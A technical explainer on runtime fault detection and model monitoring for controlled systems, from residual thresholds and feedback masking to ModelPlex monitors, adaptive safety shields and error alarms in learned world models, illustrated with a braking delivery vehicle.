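Even a sound vehicle never brakes exactly as its model predicts, because loads vary and brake pads heat up. If the model is accurate to within 10%, the residual in a sound vehicle can reach 0.5 m/s² when it brakes at 5 m/s², but only 0.2 m/s² when it brakes at 2 m/s². To avoid false alarms in hard stops, engineers would set a fixed threshold at 0.5 m/s². If the brakes then lose 20% of their force, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² produces a residual of about 0.4 m/s², which is too small to trigger the alarm. An adaptive threshold, set at 10% of the commanded deceleration, would detect the fault.

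Some real changes stay within the allowance for model error. A vehicle that started out braking 10% better than its model can lose 18% of its braking before it falls 10% below the model. Tightening the threshold would cause false alarms on healthy vehicles. Chow and Willsky therefore look for the residual that performs best under the worst-case model error. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) addresses the same trade-off between false and missed alarms when the disturbances are uncertain.

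Mohammadi and colleagues measured this trade-off using data from a petrol engine on a test bench, a truck's exhaust-treatment system in a workshop and a simulated pair of water tanks. Neural networks trained on fault-free data predicted each reading and its standard deviation, and the threshold was 2.58 standard deviations. Where the networks' predictions differed too much, the system treated the conditions as unfamiliar and drew no conclusion. The table gives the share of fault-free samples with a false alarm, followed by the share of faulty samples with no alarm.

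| System | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold | Adaptive threshold, unfamiliar samples set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 4.3% / 14.2% | 1.2% / 15.1% | 1.2% / 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | 15.0% / 36.5% | 3.8% / 47.9% | 3.7% / 50.9% |
| Petrol engine | 2.5% / 34.6% | 0.5% / 35.9% | 0.5% / 38.4% |

On the engine, the adaptive threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms and missed only 1.3 percentage points more of the faulty samples. On the truck, a similar reduction in false alarms came with a much larger increase in missed faulty samples. Setting unfamiliar samples aside hardly changed the false-alarm rate and always increased the misses, since a fault can itself create unfamiliar conditions. It did help identify which fault had occurred. On the water tanks, it cut the rate of alarms in residuals that a given fault should not affect from 9.1% to 2.2%.

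Even the fixed threshold, which missed the fewest faults, detected only about 63% to 86% of faulty samples, depending on the system. But a lasting fault produces many samples, so a system that misses some of them may still detect the fault later. The comparison doesn't show which threshold is better at the same false-alarm rate. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that matching the rates would have meant tuning the system on the evaluation data.

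### Could any allowed disturbance explain the readings?

Engineers can check whether a residual is possible under the model, rather than whether it is improbable. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, start from a model with explicit limits on its noise and its own errors. They test whether any combination of noise and model error within those limits could have produced a given record of commands and readings. If none could, the record invalidates the model. A later experiment may still refute a model that passes, so they call "model validation" a misleading name.

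The braking model might allow the true deceleration to be 0.9 to 1.1 times the command, plus or minus 0.3 m/s² for wind and slope. If the brakes lose 20% of their force, a command of 2 m/s² produces 1.6 m/s². This is consistent with the model, because the lowest value it allows is 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.5 m/s². A command of 4 m/s² produces 3.2 m/s², which is below the lowest allowed value of 0.9 × 4 − 0.3 = 3.3 m/s², so the model is wrong.

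Several readings together can rule out a model that is consistent with each reading alone. Suppose the vehicle slows at 2.4 m/s² on a command of 2, and at 3.5 on a command of 4. The model fits the first reading only if its multiplier is at least 1.05, and the second only if it is at most 0.95. No single value fits both, so the readings rule out the model unless the multiplier may change between stops.

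Smith and Doyle also propose computing, while the system runs, the smallest noise and model error that would explain the data. A slow rise in these quantities would suggest gradual deterioration, and a sudden jump would suggest a failure. Their method uses frequency-domain data, but they mention that Kameshwar Poolla was studying a version for data sampled at regular intervals, which suits a running monitor better.

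A monitor that rechecks its whole history at every step soon becomes too slow. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, address this problem for systems that switch between several modes of behaviour. They call a fault T-detectable if T readings are always enough to distinguish it from normal operation. For such a fault, the monitor can keep only the latest T readings without weakening its guarantee.

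Aircraft makers want guarantees of this kind because an electronic fault can make a control surface, such as an aileron, oscillate and put extra loads on the structure. If the flight computer can't detect the oscillation within a few cycles, designers have to strengthen the structure, which adds weight. The Airbus A350 already flies with a certified detector for these faults. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) describes another, which won a competition on a benchmark built by Airbus and Stellenbosch University.

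The fault detector has to allow for large uncertainties, such as a hydraulic pressure anywhere from 15 to 29 N/mm². It raises an alarm only when the mismatch between model and readings is larger than the permitted parameters, neglected dynamics and sensor noise could cause together. The detector was also run on two hours of fault-free flight recordings. Even a perfect record over two hours would be compatible with more than one false alarm an hour, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof that faults alone can trigger the alarm. That proof depends on the assumed limits for the parameters, neglected dynamics and noise being right.

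Wide limits protect against false alarms, but they also let a wrong model pass the test. If the braking model allowed 2 m/s² for wind and slope, a drop in deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s² would never refute it. Safety claims with open-ended exceptions have the same problem.

### How feedback hides a change

Most controllers correct their own errors, which removes the evidence that something has changed. An integral controller keeps raising its command as long as the output falls short of the target. If an actuator loses 20% of its effect, the controller eventually raises the command by 25% (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the output returns to normal.

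Suppose a vehicle should slow at 2 m/s², but its worn brakes deliver only 1.6. Every tenth of a second, the controller adds half the remaining shortfall to its command. The shortfall falls from 0.4 to 0.24 m/s² after one correction and to about 0.002 after ten. A monitor of tracking error, the gap between target and output, has less than a second to detect the fault. If the brakes wear out over months, the controller's corrections keep the error too small to notice.

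A monitor that compares the command with the response can still detect the mismatch. The command has settled at 2.5 m/s², so the model predicts a deceleration of 2.5, but the vehicle slows at only 2.0. This residual of 0.5 is permanent. It also shows that a full command of 5 m/s² would now produce only 4, a danger that is not apparent in normal driving. *Detection and Identification of Loss of Efficiency Faults of Flight Actuators* (Ossmann and Varga, 2015) develops model-based detectors for similar losses in aircraft, caused for example by a damaged surface or a loss of power.

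Feedback control can mask drift. In *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026) simulated a control loop and added a drift to its measured output. The drift grew to more than five times the largest target value, yet the tracking error looked almost the same as before, while the controller's command rose steadily.

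One monitor computes the energy of the command and the size of the tracking error for each stretch of time. In 100 seconds of normal operation, these pairs of values stayed close to a straight line. The monitor then applies CUSUM and two other tests to the distance from that line. CUSUM raised an alarm after about 40 seconds with a mild drift, and promptly with a drift three times as large. These are single simulated runs of a simple linear system, so they give no detection rate. The method also needs a target that keeps changing, because in steady operation all the points fall in one place and there is no line to fit.

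If the drift comes from a faulty sensor, feedback hides it and pushes the real output off target, because the controller keeps the false reading on target.

Changing the controller can make the same fault easier or harder to detect. *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control* (Sun and Qin, 2018) reports a simulation in which a fault shifted the average command by 2.05 standard deviations, just above the alarm limit of 2. With feedback on, the command kept varying around its new average, so the monitor missed nearly half the faulty samples. With feedback off, the command stayed at its shifted value, and the monitor caught every faulty sample. Few operators would turn off a vehicle's feedback control to improve monitoring, but a controller that varies its commands less can also make faults easier to detect.

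### Changes that no residual can reveal

No monitor can detect certain changes. In the parity equation, this happens when every set of weights that cancels the unknown state and disturbances also cancels the fault. An ordinary state or disturbance could then have produced the same effect on the readings as the fault. Nyberg and Nielsen conclude that detectability is a property of the system and its sensors rather than of the residual.

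For instance, a 5% downhill slope reduces a vehicle's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². A 10% loss of braking force has the same effect when the commanded deceleration is 5 m/s². If the vehicle measures only its speed, and the slope may vary freely from moment to moment, no residual that is unaffected by slope can detect the loss. A map of the slopes would make the loss detectable.

Nyberg and Nielsen also identify an intermediate case. In their example of a cart that balances a pole, a constant error in the position sensor can cause only a brief residual, when the error first appears. The equations of motion are the same wherever the cart is on its track, so after the initial jump, a cart whose sensor reads 10 cm too high produces the same readings as a healthy cart 10 cm further along. If the error builds up slowly, even the initial residual may be too small to distinguish from the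 noise.

Engineers can look for such blind spots by counting equations and unknowns, even before they know any of the model's parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of three connected water tanks, described by 12 equations with 10 unknowns. The two surplus equations make checks possible. With one sensor instead of three, there would be 10 equations for 10 unknowns, leaving no equations for checks. Even when a surplus shows that a residual can exist, the residual may be too small to distinguish from noise.

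Engineers can sometimes detect a fault without being able to tell where it is. In the aircraft benchmark, the detector receives only the desired and measured positions of the control surface. Keijzer and colleagues note that these signals aren't enough to distinguish a fault in the actuator's current from one in its position sensor. But the detector can still do its main job, which is to detect the dangerous oscillation that either fault can cause.

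### Using a test signal

Active fault diagnosis changes the commands to produce evidence that normal operation doesn't provide. Braking at two different strengths distinguishes a steady slope from a brake fault. The slope reduces braking by 0.5 m/s² at any command, whereas a 10% loss of braking reduces it by 0.5 m/s² at a command of 5 m/s² but by only 0.1 m/s² at a command of 1 m/s².

Engineers can calculate how strong a test must be. With the limits used above, a healthy vehicle given a command u decelerates by at least 0.9u − 0.3. After a 40% loss, the multiplier lies between 0.54 and 0.66, so the vehicle decelerates by at most 0.66u + 0.3. These ranges stop overlapping once u exceeds 2.5 m/s², so a single test above that level is certain to give the right answer if the limits hold. For a 20% loss, the command would have to exceed 30 m/s², which no road vehicle could achieve. To detect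 that loss with the same certainty, engineers would first need a more accurate model or a better measurement of wind and slope.

Tests can disturb the system's operation. Half a second of braking at 2.5 m/s² slows the vehicle by 1.25 m/s and may surprise the driver behind. Baldo and colleagues review earlier work that added small sinusoidal signals to an aircraft's commands, or slightly changed a quadrotor's commands to steer it into states where an intermittent fault shows up. A more drastic method briefly alters the controller so that a faulty machine becomes unstable, which makes the fault obvious very quickly. Baldo and colleagues warn that such interference during normal operation may compromise safety and stability.

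The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum formulated this conflict in general terms around 1960 in his theory of dual control. A command both moves the machine and produces information about it, and the best command for one purpose is often poor for the other. For example, if a vehicle's controller has only an uncertain estimate of the road's grip, it may brake gently to be safe and so never collect the data needed to measure that grip.

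In principle, the best command accounts for how each possible reading would improve later decisions. The number of possible futures grows so quickly that engineers can solve the problem exactly only in very simple cases. They usually approximate the solution by adding a small test signal or by rewarding commands that reduce uncertainty. For the delivery fleet, a test stop on an empty street is worthwhile if the result could change how fast the vehicle drives on the next busy street.

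## Can a safety proof supply its own alarm?

Control engineers usually have to choose which residuals to watch and how large they may grow. A safety proof can determine much of this, because it rests on explicit assumptions about what the controller does and how the machine responds. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover to turn these assumptions into checks that run while the machine is in use, and to prove that the safety result applies whenever the checks pass. Dalrymple and colleagues' designs for guaranteed safe AI need checks of this kind.

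### From a proof to a monitor

The method starts from a hybrid program, which models both a computer's separate decisions and a machine's continuous motion. The program loops through two parts. The first lists the actions the controller may take in each state, and the second contains differential equations for the physics, which run until the controller's next decision. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains how engineers prove such programs safe with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They have used it on ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

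The delivery vehicle's controller may always brake, and the proof assumes that this slows the vehicle at B = 5 m/s² or more. Suppose the vehicle can also accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and that the controller makes a new decision every t = 0.1 s. If the vehicle accelerates for one cycle from 10 m/s, it covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s, and then needs 10.2²/10 = 10.4 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the gap to the obstacle is more than 11.4 m. For any speed v, the condition is

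gap > v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(A·t²/2 + t·v)

ModelPlex derives a controller monitor and a model monitor from the proved model. The controller monitor checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. If a learned driving program commands acceleration with a gap of 11 m, the monitor rejects the action and the vehicle brakes instead. The model monitor checks the physics by taking the last two measured states and raising an alarm if no run of the model leads from the first to the second. This applies Smith and Doyle's idea of refuting a model to one step at a time.

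An alarm that monitors safety directly sounds when the gap reaches zero, which is too late to prevent the collision. Engineers could also monitor the proof's invariant, a condition that every pass through the loop preserves. Here the invariant is that the gap is at least v²/2B. An alarm on the invariant is also too late, because once the invariant fails, even the proved controller may be unable to stop in time.

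To derive the model monitor, the prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. It cannot prove this for arbitrary states, so it solves the differential equations and removes everything that is always true. The arithmetic that remains is the monitor. For a water tank with level x and inflow f, the monitor checks, among other things, that the new level equals the old level plus f times the elapsed time, and that f is within its limits. If the measured numbers satisfy the monitor, the proof is complete for that one step. The formulas are short enough to evaluate quickly. Controller monitors for a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a robot contained 78 to 163 operators, and the prover derived each in under 24 seconds.

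The model monitor's correctness theorem applies if engineers have proved the model safe, the system starts in a state that the proof covers, and the monitor tracks every variable that matters to the proof. Then, as long as every pair of successive states has passed the check, the current state is safe and satisfies the invariant. Other variables, such as the water's temperature, may change freely.

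Mitsch and Platzer simulated the water tank with a two-second control cycle. The controller monitor blocked an unsafe inflow at 4 seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds the tank filled slightly faster than the controller had commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this because the controller had not made an error, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough that draining the tank still prevented an overflow.

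*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the executable program and evaluates the result on commercially available robots. Safety then depends on whether the physical model matches reality, and the monitors check this as the robot moves.

### When the alarm comes too late

On the polished road, the vehicle's true braking is 3 m/s². The first time it brakes from 10 m/s, its speed after one cycle is 9.7 m/s. The model allows at most 9.5 m/s, so the model monitor fires. With exact speed readings, the monitor detects the loss of grip in one step, whereas CUSUM needed about 24 noisy readings to detect the same loss.

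But the monitor fires only when the vehicle brakes. Accelerating at 2 m/s² looks the same on both roads, so nothing contradicts the model until the vehicle approaches an obstacle. The proof allows the controller to wait until the gap is 11.4 m before braking, but the vehicle then needs 16.7 m to stop. The alarm comes a tenth of a second after braking starts and triggers the fallback, which is to brake, as the vehicle is already doing. It hits the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s.

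This does not contradict the theorem. Until that first braking step, the vehicle had hit nothing and the gap was at least v²/2B, using the model's value of B. On the polished road, meeting that condition no longer meant the vehicle could stop in time.

Mitsch and Platzer recognise that the model monitor can fire too late, so they add a third monitor, the prediction monitor. It checks that the invariant will still hold at the end of the next cycle if the physics departs from the model by no more than an assumed limit. Suppose the limit allows braking to fall to 3 m/s². A vehicle at 10 m/s must then start braking with a gap of 10.4 m instead of 10 m, so that the invariant still holds a tenth of a second later. After a second cycle of weak braking, though, the gap is almost 0.4 m too short.

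The prediction monitor's margin therefore covers the time until the alarm, but not a lasting loss of grip. For that, the vehicle needs a fallback proved safe with the weaker braking, which must start braking at least 16.7 m from the obstacle. If nobody can bound how far the world departs from the model, no monitor can guarantee safety. Occasionally testing the brakes on an empty street, as in active fault diagnosis, would at least trigger the alarm earlier.

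### Allowing for noisy sensors

A monitor that requires an exact match would raise alarms constantly with real sensors. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with a known limit on their error, and to actuators whose effect differs from the command by a limited amount. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the model fits none of the true values that the readings allow. The safety theorem still holds if the sensors stay within their limit and the controller leaves enough margin for all of those values.

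This tolerance can hide a steady departure from the model. Suppose speed readings may be off by up to 0.15 m/s, and the braking vehicle reads 10.0, 9.7 and 9.4 m/s in successive cycles. True speeds of 10.1 and 9.6 m/s would explain the first two readings, and true speeds of 9.8 and 9.3 m/s would explain the last two. A monitor that checks each pair separately therefore raises no alarm, however long the pattern continues.

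But the two explanations contradict each other. The first pair fits the model only if the middle speed was at most 9.65 m/s, and the second only if it was at least 9.75 m/s. The 2018 paper therefore includes a monitor that carries the range of still-possible true values from one step to the next. On these readings, it fires after the second braking cycle. Checking the pairs separately can also support a safety guarantee, but only with a controller that allows for a new sensor error at every step, and such a controller hardly lets the vehicle move.

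In simulations with exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors on the water tank, 94% of the steps the monitors passed fit the model, and the monitors passed 93% of all the steps that fit it.

### Acting after the model has failed

Once the model monitor detects a mismatch between the observations and the model, the controller monitor's approvals are no longer justified either, because it approves actions using the same model. Fulton and Platzer took this into account in 2018 when they developed Justified Speculative Control, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. While the observations fit the model, the program may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. After a mismatch, it may choose any action.

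On the polished road, the vehicle could then try to steer around the obstacle, a maneuver the proof does not cover. This might prevent the collision, but Fulton and Platzer acknowledge in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the earlier method gives no formal guarantee once the model's assumptions fail.

Their newer method, model update learning, starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. To produce them, engineers use transformations that change a model and its proof together. One adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, and another lets a stationary obstacle move in a circle. While the system runs, the algorithm repeats these steps:

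1. It discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last observed step.
2. It finds the actions that the controller monitors of all the remaining models allow.
3. It chooses one of these actions, and an active version of the algorithm favours actions that would help to rule out more models.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has three candidate models, in which full braking is exactly 3, 4 or 5 m/s². At 10 m/s, it may accelerate only if the gap is more than 18.4, 14.0 or 11.4 m respectively, so it must start with the 18.4 m limit. Accelerating would not distinguish the candidates, but braking fully for one cycle would, because the speed would fall to 9.7, 9.6 or 9.5 m/s. If it falls to 9.5 m/s, the other two candidates are ruled out, and the vehicle may then accelerate at 10 m/s whenever the gap is more than 11.4 m.

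Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the original candidates is accurate, even if nobody knows which one, and the remaining candidates always have at least one allowed action in common. A candidate is accurate if its proof is valid and the world never responds to an allowed action in a way the model rules out. The accurate model's monitor never rejects a real step, so the algorithm never discards that model. The system also takes only actions that this model allows, so the model's safety proof covers the whole run.

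They also prove that the active version eventually discards every wrong model, with probability approaching 1, if there is always an action that would reveal the model's error and is safe according to every candidate model. A delivery vehicle can usually meet this condition by tapping its brakes, unless another vehicle is close behind.

In a simulated test of cruise control, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. It was constant during each training episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, model update learning caused no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and earned more reward. The candidate models included the true one, so this is evidence of how well the method works when the theorem's premise holds.

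### When every candidate is wrong

If the premise fails, the vehicle can be in danger before any alarm. Suppose the two candidate models assume braking of 4 and 5 m/s², but the true braking is 3 m/s². The vehicle may accelerate until the gap is 14.0 m. Its first full braking shows that both models are wrong, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s.

The basic algorithm also lifts all restrictions when it rules out its last candidate model. It permits any action that is safe under every remaining model, and when none remain, every action meets that condition. This is worrying because the restrictions disappear just when the evidence shows that none of the algorithm's proofs apply. Engineers would have to add a separate rule that switches to a fallback.

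Change over time can cause the same problem even if the right model was on the original list. The first brake test on a sound road eliminates the models with 3 and 4 m/s². Months later, the road has become polished and braking on it rules out the model with 5 m/s², but the algorithm does not bring back the one with 3.

One remedy is to restore the full list from time to time. Fulton and Platzer do this in a second simulation, when a car finishes crossing an intersection and has to start watching for a pedestrian. They require the car to be in a safe starting state for the next task at each reset. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean returning to a gap of 18.4 m before each reset. Alternatively, engineers could define the candidates as "at least 3", "at least 4" and "at least 5". But strong braking would never refute "at least 3", so the vehicle would have to keep the longer gap permanently.

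### One proof with unknown numbers

Engineers can leave some numbers in a proof unspecified and estimate them during use, instead of keeping a list of models. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming framework for this. A shield is a program that overrides unsafe actions, as the controller monitor does. The paper's basic example is a train that has to stop before a given point, and the train's condition for accelerating is equivalent to the delivery vehicle's.

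In the adaptive version, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ (theta) and φ (phi) are unknown constants. The proof covers every allowed value of θ and φ, provided the shield has correct bounds on them. If the strongest braking command is B, the shield relies on a deceleration of B times the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ.

Suppose φ is known to be zero for the delivery vehicle. If engineers know only that θ is at least 0.6, the shield can rely on 0.6 × 5 = 3 m/s² and requires 18.4 m before it allows the vehicle to accelerate. If measurements raise the lower bound to 0.9, the shield can rely on 4.5 m/s² and requires 12.6 m.

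The shield estimates θ by comparing responses to two different commands, which cancels φ. If braking commands of 1 and 5 m/s² produce decelerations of 0.9 and 4.5 m/s², θ is (4.5 − 0.9)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. Real measurements are noisy, so the shield combines many of them and allows for the remaining error. For each estimation rule, the framework generates a statement that an expert has to prove to show that the rule is sound. The overall safety guarantee is probabilistic, because noise could still produce a wrong bound.

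The unknown can also vary from place to place. In another example, the train runs on a track whose slope is unknown but changes only gradually, so a bound measured at one point gives bounds nearby that loosen with distance. A delivery fleet might map a street's grip the same way. Feng and colleagues illustrate the framework with four case studies and show that agents can learn when to use their "safety budget" on new estimates.

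All this works only for quantities that stay the same. The shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one. If it established in spring that θ was at least 0.9, and the road then wore down until θ was 0.6, it would keep the old bound and allow the vehicle to accelerate when the gap was too small. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the response stops following the formula, as it might on standing water. Engineers could run a ModelPlex model monitor alongside the shield to detect this, but the monitor might again fire only when the vehicle brakes for an obstacle.

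### Scoring a model that gives probabilities

Many models give probabilities for what will happen next, so a single observation rarely refutes them. The monitor in *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead scores such a model's predictions. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state, and the monitor then compares these probabilities with what happened.

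One of their measures, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives the vehicle a 90% chance of stopping in time and a 10% chance of overrunning. If it stops in time, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it overruns, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average score is 0.18 if the probabilities are right, but 0.5 if the vehicle stops in time only 70% of the time.

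The monitor calculates an interval for the average expected score so far. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas's bounds, the interval stays valid however often engineers check it. The method assumes only that the score has fixed limits and that the real probabilities for each step are settled before the model makes its prediction. Those probabilities may change from step to step in any way. The interval describes only past performance, and Henzinger and colleagues accept that without further assumptions, nobody can infer from it how well the model will predict in the future.

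A score also can't show on its own whether a model is wrong, because a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5, the same as the badly wrong braking model above. A second version of the monitor therefore compares two models on the same observations and selects the better-scoring one once the interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight Markov chains, systems that move between states at random with fixed probabilities. They made two faulty models of each chain, one with small random changes to the probabilities and one with the probabilities inverted, so that likely steps became unlikely. The table shows how many observations the monitor needed on average to choose between a faulty model and a reference.

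| Faulty model | Against the true model | Against a model in which all states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted probabilities | 29 to 52, true model better on all eight chains | 41 to 78, reference better on all eight |
| Small random changes | 71 to 105, true model better on five chains, no verdict within 1,000 on three | 63 to 562, faulty model better on seven chains, no verdict within 1,000 on one |

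The first comparison is unrealistic, because engineers who had the true model would use it. In the second, a model with small errors easily beats a crude reference. The model does predict better, but a safety proof may depend on exactly the probability it gets wrong. If reality differs from both models, the monitor can only pick the one that has predicted better, and engineers have to decide what score is too poor to accept. Averaging also dilutes a late change, as it does in the tests that track average loss since deployment.

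A weighted version of the monitor gives more importance to the predictions that a proof depends on. In one example, the safety proof relies on the model's prediction that the system can never leave a certain group of states. When steps out of that group were given extra weight, the monitor detected the difference between the model and reality sooner. But engineers have to choose suitable weights in advance, and the estimates take longer to settle.

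### How confident is each assumption?

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring a proof's assumptions separately and estimating the probability that each one holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline using sonar and neural networks. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands roughly as its model predicts, that it measures its distance from the pipeline accurately enough, and that it neither misses obstacles nor detects ones that aren't there.

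Engineers first work out when each assumption matters. The risk is a false detection while the vehicle is reacting to a detected obstacle, and a missed obstacle when it has detected nothing. (The paper's formula reverses these cases, but the explanation beside it is clear.) Leaving out assumptions that are irrelevant at the time keeps overall confidence from being needlessly low.

The remaining probabilities can't just be multiplied, because one cause may break several assumptions at once. Murky water, for example, could make the sonar miss an obstacle and misjudge the distance to the pipeline. If four assumptions each hold with 90% probability, the chance that all four hold is 66% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 90% depending on how they are related. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to estimate these relationships from training data and simulations. Their position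 paper contains no experiments to show how accurate the combined figure would be.

If the individual probabilities are accurate and the list of assumptions is complete, the combined figure is a lower bound on the chance that the mission is safe. But an assumption that nobody listed has no monitor. If the delivery fleet's engineers monitored sensor accuracy and obstacle movement but left out grip, the combined confidence could stay at 99% on the polished road.

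## Do learned world models notice when they are wrong?

Engineers can derive checks from the assumptions listed in a safety proof. A neural network that learned from recordings how the world responds to actions has no such list, so its designers need another sign that a prediction is wrong.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes the two main parts of a learned world model. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state. A predictor takes the latent state and a planned action and outputs the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor produces a forecast many steps long.

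A planner then searches for actions with a good forecast. The cross-entropy method, a common planner, draws a few hundred random action sequences, runs each through the model and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. It then draws new sequences close to the ones it kept and repeats. The robot usually carries out the first few actions of the resulting sequence, then plans again. Other systems, such as DreamerV3, use the forecasts to train a policy, a network that picks actions directly. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a policy trained this way can keep the model's biases even if it never uses the model again.

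### Why planners find the model's mistakes

Some plans get a good predicted score because they would work well, and others because the model is too optimistic about them. Choosing the plan with the best predicted score favours both kinds. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen plan will look about 3.2 better than it is. With only ten plans, it would look about 1.5 better. Searching more plans therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less trustworthy, even though the model hasn't changed.

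Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. In Wall, a simulated task where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 rounds. After those rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that at least one earlier plan had solved.

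The failures were traced to an error in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both distances, and its error on held-out data was normal. But it underestimated how far an action moves the agent, so the search settled on actions that were too large. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

The effect varies a lot. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. Replanning helps. Under Wall's usual test rules, which stop each search after ten rounds and let the agent plan again, the same planner succeeded 88% of the time by its second plan.

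Other work from 2026 suggests that the amount of search and the range of actions matter more than the type of planner. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with one that only samples. All overestimated their returns by similar amounts, and the paper found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploited the model more than sampling alone. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns that scoring more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. *Back on Track* (2026) therefore searches only near the actions of an existing policy, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

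Ordinary tests on held-out data may not reveal that a world model is wrong. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies the related case of a reward function learned from preferences. One such function was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its ranking of the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. The held-out comparisons came from ordinary behaviour, and the planner was searching outside it.

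### Asking several models

Two papers from 2020 addressed this problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown ones. In practice, it trains several networks on the same recordings and calls a combination unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The networks learn similar answers where data are plentiful, but have little to make them agree elsewhere.

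During planning, any unknown combination leads to an artificial end state with a heavy penalty. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's real performance is at least its performance in this pessimistic model, minus an allowance for errors in the known region and in the starting conditions.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the estimated model error, so a policy can pass briefly through states where the model is uncertain if the reward outweighs the penalty. It estimates the error from the variance that the networks predict for their own outputs, rather than from disagreement between the networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) extends this approach to real robots.

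Disagreement among networks is a useful signal, but networks trained on the same data can share its errors. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues raised success from 39% to 61% by penalising disagreement among five predictors, compared with 82% when the data was correct.

More basically, disagreement between networks can miss a change in the world that happens after training. Suppose a delivery vehicle carries five networks, all trained on roads with good grip. On a polished road, the vehicle brakes from a familiar speed with a familiar command, and all five predict a deceleration of 5 m/s². They agree because the situation looks like their training data. The vehicle can discover that the real figure is now 3 m/s² only by comparing a prediction with what happened.

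### Alarms after the fact

Developers often discard a world model after using it to train a policy. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept DreamerV3's model running as a monitor. At each step, the model predicts the observations and rewards for the next 16 steps. Once those steps have passed, the system averages the absolute prediction errors. This average is the residual that control engineers use, except that a neural network makes the predictions instead of equations.

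In simulation, Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50% under a walking figure, which fell to its knees, and both errors rose. When they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, the observation error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick in flight, which produced a clear peak in the error. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error. Domberg and Schildbach caution that the error doesn't measure danger directly. For a car, an unexpected sideways movement may matter far more than an equally large error in the forward direction.

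Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, added an explicit threshold. Their system raises an alarm when the observation error or the reward error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. They tested it on the walking figure, a simulated four-legged robot and a real one-tenth-scale car. At the car's 20 readings a second, independent Gaussian errors would cross this threshold by chance about every 18 seconds. The real errors are not independent, because successive 15-step forecasts overlap, so the actual rate could be quite different.

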